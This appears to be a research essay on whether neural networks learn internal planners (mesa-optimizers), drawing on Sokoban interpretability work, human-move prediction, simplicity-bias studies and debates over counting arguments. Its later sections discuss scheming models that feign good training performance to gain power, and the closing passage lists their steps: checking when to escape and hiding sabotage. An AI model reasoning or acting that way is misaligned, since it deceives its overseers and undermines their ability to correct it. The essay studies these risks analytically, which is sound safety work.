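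Finding a plan in a network's activations doesn't prove that the network compared plans. Taufeeque and colleagues tentatively concluded that the network they studied did not, because they found no sign that it assigned values to competing plans. The time it needed was unrelated to the number of positions a standard search program examined on the same level. They also found a plan that affected behavior in a feedforward network, so having a plan doesn't require recurrence.

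Some of the same researchers then worked out much of the algorithm in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025). They found that parts of the network's memory act as maps of the board, each for one direction of movement. A high value on a square in the "right" map means a box there will go right. The network starts by marking squares next to boxes and targets. Its weights then extend the paths one square at a time, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, in a straight line unless something is in the way. Walls produce negative values that travel back along a path and erase it, so another can take its place. If two paths leave the same square, each suppresses the other until only the stronger one remains.

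To test this account, Taufeeque and colleagues erased what 59 of these maps had carried over from earlier steps, and the solve rate fell by 57.6%. Erasing the 37 other parts of the memory lowered it by 10.5%. They also made the weights that extend paths 1.4 times as strong, which let the network solve a 40-by-40 level, although it had trained only on 10-by-10 levels. They found the same mechanisms in four other training runs.

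*Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, slides for a 2026 conference talk by Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, concludes that the network it studies is a mesa-optimizer. The slides define search as an algorithm that considers many plans and picks the best by some criterion. The network counts as a planner because it builds competing paths and chooses between them. Its criterion is odd, however, because the strength of a path doesn't reflect its length. The network usually takes the shorter path only because that path connects to the target first, and the researchers exploited this to make it take the longer of two paths.

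This result contradicts the strong claim that gradient descent can't produce inner search, but not the argument about feedforward networks. Sokoban is a favorable case for planning, because the network reuses the same weights at every square and every step, and players who don't look ahead do badly. The result also doesn't show that the planner emerged because it was compact. At 16 bits per parameter, the network takes about 20 million bits, enough to store many copies of a conventional Sokoban program, though parameter counts overstate a network's real complexity.

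Recurrent networks may also learn to plan when a task doesn't force them to. Simmons-Edler, Badman and Rajan (2026), in *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, trained agents to find food and water in a world of 96 by 96 cells while avoiding predators. The agents had no planning objective, but a decoder could accurately predict their positions 50 to 100 steps ahead from their activations. This is weaker evidence than the Sokoban work, because the positions of an agent that follows a regular circuit between food patches are also predictable. Simmons-Edler and colleagues describe the planning as implicit.

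### Search as a predictor of human moves

All these networks learned to act, but a predictor of many agents should be tested on whether adding search improves its forecasts of what people do. In an earlier attempt in chess, researchers added a standard engine's search settings to Maia, the family of networks trained on human moves, and it predicted human moves less accurately.

Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, found settings that worked. Their method starts from an imitation policy τ, which gives the probability of each move according to human games. The search then looks for a policy π that does well without departing too far from τ. In the version for the board game Diplomacy, it maximizes

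expected reward − λ·D(π‖τ).

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which, with logarithms to base 2, is the average number of extra bits needed to encode moves drawn from π with a code designed for τ. A very large λ reproduces the imitation policy, and a λ of zero gives ordinary search for the best move.

For chess and Go they used Monte Carlo tree search, which extends a tree of possible moves one line at a time and has a setting that plays a similar role to λ. It examined just 50 lines per move. The table shows how often each method's first choice matched the person's move.

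| Players | Imitation alone | With search, best setting | With search, weakest pull toward imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, rated about 1100 | 51.1% | 51.3% | 47.4% |
| Chess, rated about 1500 | 52.4% | 52.9% | 50.1% |
| Chess, rated about 1900 | 53.2% | 54.3% | 52.4% |
| Go professionals | 57.8% | 58.5% | 57.1% |

The gains are small, and picking the best of five settings overstates them a little. But the standard errors are about 0.1 points or less, and at least two settings beat imitation in every row. Search also improved the probabilities assigned to human moves, which determine code length.

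Even a small saving per move can justify storing a search routine, because the routine is short and the record of games is very large. If search saved only 0.01 bits per move, a 5,000-bit routine would be worth storing after 500,000 moves, or roughly 6,000 games. Jacob and colleagues used imitation networks trained on about 10 million games each. The best description of these players probably includes some search, although most of the predictive accuracy still comes from the imitation network. Search that was only weakly constrained to match human habits predicted moves less accurately than no search.

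In Diplomacy, however, where seven players move at the same time, search didn't improve prediction accuracy. The program looked one turn ahead, considering up to 30 likely actions for each player. Its best setting for prediction only matched the imitation policy's accuracy, though it scored 1.4 times as much in play. Search that ignored the imitation policy predicted people's actions much less well. By description length, the search routine wasn't worth storing, at least when prediction is measured by accuracy. One turn may be too shallow to capture how people plan, or their plans may depend on expectations about each other that the program didn't model.

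### Agents who plan to different depths

The chess results also suggest that no single planning depth fits all players. Search improved predictions by 0.2 points for the weakest players and 1.1 points for the strongest, and the best setting for the strongest allowed larger departures from imitation. Jacob and colleagues consider this consistent with stronger players planning more deeply. The evidence is indirect because they varied how strongly the search was held to imitation, not the depth of the search tree.

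A planner that looks further ahead than an agent does will predict moves that the agent never finds. The predictor can correct each wrong prediction, or it can store a depth for each agent, which takes 3 bits if there are eight possible depths. If looking too far ahead causes errors on 10% of moves, and correcting them takes an average of 0.63 bits per move, then storing the right depth saves bits after five moves, provided that it removes all the errors.

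Usually it will remove only some. Suppose an extra parameter takes b bits per agent, using it adds c bits to the shared program, and it reduces each agent's corrections from r to r′. Then it shortens the total description when

N·(r − r′ − b) > c.

For example, suppose the data include 100 moves from each agent, and specifying an agent's planning depth takes 3 bits and cuts the error rate from 10% to 5%. Corrections fall from about 63 bits to 37 per agent, a saving of 23 bits after subtracting the 3 bits for depth. If the code for variable depth takes 200 bits, adding it shortens the total description when there are nine or more agents.

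Planning depth can also vary within one agent. On levels that the Sokoban network solved only with extra thinking time, it pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early when it didn't have that time. A single stored depth would therefore describe the network inaccurately, but a shared rule that links depth to available time could describe its behavior both with and without the extra time. A rule can also set search strength from a chess player's rating, and if the rating is already part of the input, nothing more needs to be stored for each player.

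Biases should be counted the same way. The Sokoban network's weights favor going down over going right when both paths are equally good. The planner could include this bias once if every agent had it, but if agents differed, each would need at least one bit for the direction of its bias, plus a number for the strength if that varied too. With n observations, about ½·log₂ n bits is usually enough for that number, or about 5 bits for 1,000 moves.

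The parameters can still cancel the planner's advantage. In the town, the planner saved 10.3 bits per commuter compared with a 19-bit script. If accurate forecasts also require 3 bits for depth and 5 bits for one bias per commuter, the saving falls to 2.3 bits and the break-even number rises from 524 commuters to about 2,300. With a second 5-bit bias, the scripts are shorter for any number of commuters.

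## What simplicity arguments about mesa-optimizers gain from this

A predictor that stores one planner for a whole town contains a search procedure, but a mesa-optimizer also has to search on behalf of an objective of its own. Getting from one to the other takes four claims:

1. A shared planner is the shortest description of the agents.
2. Training finds short descriptions.
3. The network can reuse the planner it keeps for predicting others to choose its own outputs.
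4. The network then pursues an objective of its own.

The break-even calculations bear only on the first claim, so the other three need separate evidence. The calculations support the first claim only if the agents have many distinct goals, they mostly act as the planner forecasts, and the environment is too irregular for a rule like "north, then east, then south, then west".

### Evidence that networks favor simple functions

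A large network could fit its training examples in countless ways, most of which would give useless answers on new examples. *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2023) tests whether a preference for simple functions explains why trained networks usually give better answers. It studies functions with seven binary inputs and one binary output. The inputs have 128 possible settings, so listing a function's outputs takes 128 bits, and there are 2¹²⁸ such functions. The paper measures a function's complexity by how well a Lempel–Ziv method, which looks for repeated patterns, can compress this list.

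They gave a ten-layer network random weights 100 million times and recorded which function it computed each time. Each function's probability fell exponentially with its complexity K, about fast enough to cancel the growth in the number of functions with that complexity, which is roughly 2^K. A network with random weights was therefore about as likely to compute a simple function as a complex one, whereas a function drawn at random from the full list would almost certainly be complex.

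Mingard and colleagues then weakened this preference by making the starting weights eight times as spread out. They trained both kinds of network on 64 of the 128 inputs and tested them on the rest. The network with the weaker preference did much worse on simple targets, even though it still favored the simplest functions over the average one by a factor of about 10²⁵. Gradient descent also reached each function about as often as random weights that fit the data produced it, so the preference survives training.

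The experiment is good evidence for a simplicity bias, but it provides little evidence about planners. Every function in the experiment can be listed in 128 bits, so a 4,640-bit route-finder could never be the shortest description of one. The measure also applies to functions, not to the circuits that compute them. A route-finder computes the same function as a set of signposts, one at every junction, if both give the same directions. A bias toward simple functions could therefore lead a network to make the same forecasts as a planner without containing one.

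### Why small weights and short programs can differ

In *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) count a solution as simple if a large share of all possible weight settings give nearly the same predictions. In their two-part code, a solution that covers 1/1,024 of those settings takes 10 bits to state. Their theory uses *singular learning theory*, which studies models in which many weights can change without affecting the output. With n observations, the extra length of the code grows roughly as λ·log n, where the learning coefficient λ is half the number of parameters when no weights are redundant, and smaller when some are.

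They estimated λ for Pythia, a family of language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, and rounded the weights more and more coarsely until the loss rose by a set amount. Models with a larger λ needed finer rounding, and the relationship was nearly linear over much of training. The estimate also rose during training, so the networks became more complex. A network that adds complexity gradually could learn many useful heuristics before it comes near a planner, even if the planner would be shorter than all of them together.

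In this code the network's architecture plays the role of the programming language. Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, connects weights to ordinary program length. Training usually includes weight decay, a penalty that keeps weights small. Musat proves that in looped transformers with fixed-precision weights, the smallest weight norm that can compute a function, in suitable units, approaches

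K / log₂ K

as K grows, where K is the length of the shortest program for that function. The logarithm arises because a nonzero weight in a mostly empty network carries information through its position. If the formula held for descriptions as short as those of the town, a planner with 400 goals, at 8,858 bits, would need a norm of about 680, and the corresponding tables about 17,500.

Ivan Vendrov objected that a penalty on large weights doesn't favor short descriptions. Musat's theorem partly answers this objection, but the theorem concerns the best possible weights, which training may not find. Musat's preliminary work also suggests that common probability distributions over weights don't favor short programs in the same way.

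The theorem also requires loops. Musat cites a 2025 result by Jacot that covers a common kind of network without loops and links the weight norm to circuit size, the number of elementary operations counting every repetition. In *Risks from Learned Optimization*, Hubinger and colleagues speculated that the smallest circuit that solves a problem can't be a mesa-optimizer. If they are right, weight decay in a network without loops would discourage inner search.

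Transformers have further preferences. *Can Transformers Really Do It All?* (2026) reviews evidence that they learn the shortest RASP program that fits the data, where RASP is a language designed around a transformer's operations. It also cites work in which they favor functions whose output rarely changes when one input changes. A route-finder may not fit that preference, because closing one street can change the first turn of a trip. The activation function, the curve that each unit applies to its input, can also alter the bias. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) describes experiments in which transformers preferred simplicity so strongly that they failed to learn from noisy data built to exploit that preference. However, Shaw and colleagues cite research that points to a lack of simplicity bias. The second claim is therefore true in a loose sense, but the planner has to be simple by the network's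 standard, not only a programmer's.

### Reusing the machinery for predicting people

The third claim goes back to *Risks from Learned Optimization*, which argues that predicting people may require reasoning about optimization. Hubinger and colleagues add that a system that can do this could likely use the same machinery to do its own optimizing. They expect mesa-optimizers to be less common in tasks where modeling people doesn't help. There may be few such tasks, since a model of people can help with any data that people produced.

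In the town, the predictor could reuse only part of the route-finder to choose its own outputs. The route-finder takes a street map and a destination and returns a turn, but the predictor outputs forecasts. To choose among forecasts by search, it would need a map of each forecast's consequences, which wouldn't work with a route-finder built only for streets. It would work with a search procedure that accepts any set of states and actions, and such a procedure would be worth storing if the predictor had to forecast drivers, chess players and shoppers alike. A variety of settings may therefore matter more for reuse than a variety of destinations.

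Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) apply the idea to language models in *Conditioning Predictive Models*. They expect a good predictor of human text to contain the machinery for long-term planning, because people plan for the long term. At first the model uses this machinery only to predict, but fine-tuning with reinforcement learning could change that. A model rewarded for helpfulness may begin by predicting a very helpful agent. Training may then discard everything about that agent except its core optimization process, which would choose the model's outputs directly.

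A model fine-tuned to act as one assistant may need only one goal, which is below the break-even number for building a planner, but earlier training on many people has already built one that gradient descent can reuse. *Conditioning Predictive Models* suggests requiring the model to remain a full predictor, by mixing in ordinary prediction training or penalizing departures from its original predictions. Neither work tests reuse in an experiment, so the third claim is plausible but has little direct support.

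### How many bits a goal of its own would take

A predictor that runs a planner on other people's goals is not yet a mesa-optimizer. When it forecasts where a hospital worker driving to work will turn next, its search compares routes by how soon they reach the hospital, rather than comparing forecasts. For the next car, the predictor runs the search again with a different destination. Similarly, a chess commentator works out the best move for White and then for Black without playing for either side.

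To have a goal of its own, the predictor would have to store one and connect it to its outputs. Suppose drivers hear the forecasts and sometimes react to them, and the goal is to bring as many cars as possible through one cell. Specifying the cell takes 8.6 bits. An instruction to pick the forecasts that attract cars might take 40 characters, or 320 bits, and a model of how drivers react might take another 800. The total is about 1,129 bits, on top of about 14,000 for the predictor. These extra bits don't improve the forecasts, so simplicity bias works against a goal that is simply added to the predictor.

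A goal could still save bits by replacing the plain predictor's instruction to forecast, which might also take 320 bits. A model with its own goal could omit that instruction if it worked out that forecasting well during training would keep its goal from being changed. It would then be about 809 bits longer than the plain predictor. If both already contained the model of drivers' reactions, the difference would be only 8.6 bits, plus whatever code was needed to reason about training.

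These lengths are guesses, but they show that the comparison depends on how many bits it takes to specify prediction as the objective, and how many it takes to specify some other goal and a way to pursue it. The number of commuters has no effect, and neither does the length of the planner, which both versions contain.

### Why prediction may be easier to align

*Inner alignment* means that a mesa-optimizer pursues the objective it was trained on. *Conditioning Predictive Models* argues that inner alignment should be easier to achieve for prediction than for any other safe and competitive approach its authors know. Every capable model needs a detailed world model, so the only difference in complexity is the number of bits needed to specify the objective given that world model. Minimizing prediction error takes very few bits to specify, perhaps no more than the simplest long-term goal.

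By contrast, "satisfy human preferences" could take many bits to specify, because even a complete model of the world doesn't specify which facts count as preferences. A model might save those bits by adopting a simpler goal and working out during training what its overseers want. *Risks from Learned Optimization* uses an example from evolution to illustrate a complicated objective. Early humans would have needed an inborn model of DNA to care directly about spreading their genes, because nothing they saw revealed DNA to them. Wanting food and avoiding pain took much less to specify because both are closely tied to the senses.

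A predictive model also needs some account of where its data come from, which *Conditioning Predictive Models* calls its "camera". One camera might be whatever appeared on certain websites between 2015 and 2022. Many different rules for extending the camera to new situations fit the training data equally well, and an honest predictor has to store one of them. A deceptive model could work out during training which rule served it best, but it would need a camera for its own goal, to tell how well any state of the world meets that goal. Hubinger and colleagues expect the relative complexity of the two cameras to determine which kind of model is simpler, and they recommend collecting data as simply as possible.

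Language-model training also favors honest prediction, at least early on, because knowing about its own situation does little to help a model predict text, and the training objective doesn't directly reward long-term planning on the model's own behalf. But knowledge of its situation eventually improves the model's predictions, and nobody can check a forecast about a hypothetical world against what happens there.

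The case for easier alignment assumes that a highly capable language model isn't just a loose collection of heuristics. *Conditioning Predictive Models* rules out that possibility on the ground that predicting people should require some optimization. The evidence on compiled policies weakens this assumption. Rabinowitz and colleagues' network predicted planning agents in new mazes without any built-in planner, so the paper's conclusion doesn't follow automatically. If the assumption is wrong, the model would have less machinery to repurpose, which would further weaken the third claim.

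A predictor also doesn't need its own goal to be dangerous. If someone acts on its forecast of what an agent would do next, the result serves that agent's goal. Hubinger and colleagues are especially worried about models that predict the output of a malign AI when their users wanted the output of a capable human researcher.

### Whether scheming goals are simpler

The wider dispute concerns *schemers*, models that perform well in training as part of a plan to gain power later. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) examines the argument that simplicity bias favors them. According to this argument, many long-term goals would give a model reason to perform well in training, so training could select the simplest of these goals, while a model that values good performance for its own sake needs a more specific goal.

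Simplicity in this argument can mean either the length of the network's algorithm when rewritten as ordinary code or the number of parameters the network uses for it. Carlsmith puts more weight on parameters, because those the algorithm doesn't need are free for other uses. By this measure, a simpler goal seems to save very little. If a model had 2⁵⁰ concepts that could serve as goals, an average of 50 bits would be enough to point to one. At one parameter per bit, the saving would be around 50 parameters at most, out of perhaps a trillion.

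How much 50 bits matter depends on how training favors simplicity. If simplicity helps only by freeing parameters for other uses, 50 bits are negligible. But if training selects networks with probability proportional to 2^(−length), a network that is 50 bits shorter is favored by about 10¹⁵ to 1. The same rule would penalize anything that makes a schemer longer. Fifty bits is about six characters of code, so even a short extra routine for reasoning about training could cancel the schemer's advantage. Carlsmith allows that schemers might need such a routine.

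If simplicity were decisive, a schemer's goal should be extremely simple and might have nothing to do with its training. Carlsmith gives the example of a model that is trained to collect gold coins but ends up with the goal of maximizing hydrogen, if that were the simplest long-term goal. Carlsmith doubts such predictions and concludes that schemers probably do have simpler goals than non-schemers, but that the difference may be very small.

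### Counting goals

Carlsmith gives more weight to the number of goals that could lead to scheming. In the strict version of this counting argument, every model that does well in training is equally likely, so most would be schemers. Carlsmith doesn't rely on this version, because even with 2¹⁰⁰ scheming goals for every other goal, training could overcome the imbalance in 100 steps if each step halved the possibilities. In the looser version, which Carlsmith finds persuasive, scheming deserves substantial weight because so many goals could lead to it, at least until someone gives a reason why training would avoid them.

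Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply that the same reasoning would prove that networks never generalize. They cite a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. The number of functions that fit those examples has about 430 million digits, and almost all of them get most other sums wrong, yet the network generalized. Training can also reach bad solutions, since other researchers deliberately trained networks that fit the training data almost perfectly but did no better than chance on new data. Ordinary training avoided these solutions even though they were nearby. Belrose and Pope conclude that nobody should treat all possible outcomes of training as equally likely, and they put the chance of spontaneous scheming at perhaps 0.1% or less.

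Commenters on the essay replied that one should count weight settings rather than functions. Suppose a network has 1,000 bits of weights, and one function fixes 100 of them while another fixes 150. The first function then has 2⁵⁰ times as many weight settings as the second. Counting weight settings therefore favors simple functions and predicts generalization, in line with what Mingard and colleagues found. One commenter concluded that counting and simplicity arguments are two forms of the same argument, and that both still favor unintended goals, because a description that leaves the goal open is shorter than one that specifies helpfulness.

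This reply refutes the comparison with overfitting but doesn't establish the conclusion about goals. Another commenter asked what counting adds once simplicity supplies the weights. The commenter pointed to an agent trained on a video game that had learned to run to the right instead of collecting a coin. Moving the coin in a couple of percent of training levels was enough to correct this. A defender of counting answered cases like this one by arguing that a capable schemer would also collect the coin in those levels, so the result is weak evidence about schemers.

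A forum post from May 2026, *Counting Arguments in AI Safety*, compares the problem to Bertrand's paradox. The probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than a side of the inscribed equilateral triangle is 1/3 if one picks the chord's endpoints at random, 1/2 if one picks a point along a radius, and 1/4 if one picks the chord's midpoint. Counting goals likewise requires a choice of what to count. One commenter objected that friendly goals would be rare under almost any reasonable choice. The post's writer replied that few possible sets of DNA produce legs, yet evolution produces them repeatedly. The writer accepted that counting gives some evidence, but less the further it is from how training works.

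Belrose and Pope also doubt that an internal objective would determine behavior. They imagine a hospital system that generates many surgical plans and chooses the one that a classifier rates least likely to lead to a malpractice suit. With enough plans to choose from, it might tell staff to keep cleaning the room and never operate, because that fools the classifier. It wouldn't necessarily look for clever ways to reduce lawsuits. This is a problem for the fourth claim even when the search and the objective are both real.

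### Which arguments depend on goals and depth

About half of these arguments depend on the goals or planning depth of the agents being predicted.

| Argument | Depends on the number of distinct goals? | Depends on planning depth? |
|---|---|---|
| A shared planner is the shortest description | Yes | Yes, if the number of situations grows quickly with depth |
| Networks favor simple functions | No | No |
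| A model can reuse machinery for predicting people | Yes, since the planner must exist first | Yes, for the same reason |
| Prediction is a simple objective | No | No |
| Many possible goals lead to scheming | No | No |
| Scheming goals are simpler | Hardly | No |
| A separate place for goals is expensive | Yes | No |
| Scheming requires extra reasoning | No | Yes |

The counting argument is about goals the model might acquire, but the break-even number is about goals that other agents already have, so a more varied town doesn't support the counting argument. Doubling the number of goals the model stores adds only one bit to a pointer to one of them.

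Goal diversity matters more for how efficiently a system can keep goals separate from the machinery that pursues them. Belrose and Pope quote Beren Millidge's point that full separation is inefficient because the system has to keep information that is useless for its current goal. That is a good reason to doubt that a system trained for one task would separate the two. The objection is weaker for a predictor of many drivers, which needs a new goal for each car and can use information that is irrelevant to one driver to predict another. But the resulting slot holds the drivers' goals, and this doesn't explain why the predictor would put one of its own there.

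Scheming requires extra reasoning. Carlsmith lists deciding to perform well in training, checking whether it is time to escape, and hiding any sabotage in the meantime. A model that already predicts people who plan years ahead may have much of the code for this, so having such people in the training data could reduce the extra bits needed to specify it. The model would still have to spend time on the reasoning while doing its ordinary work.
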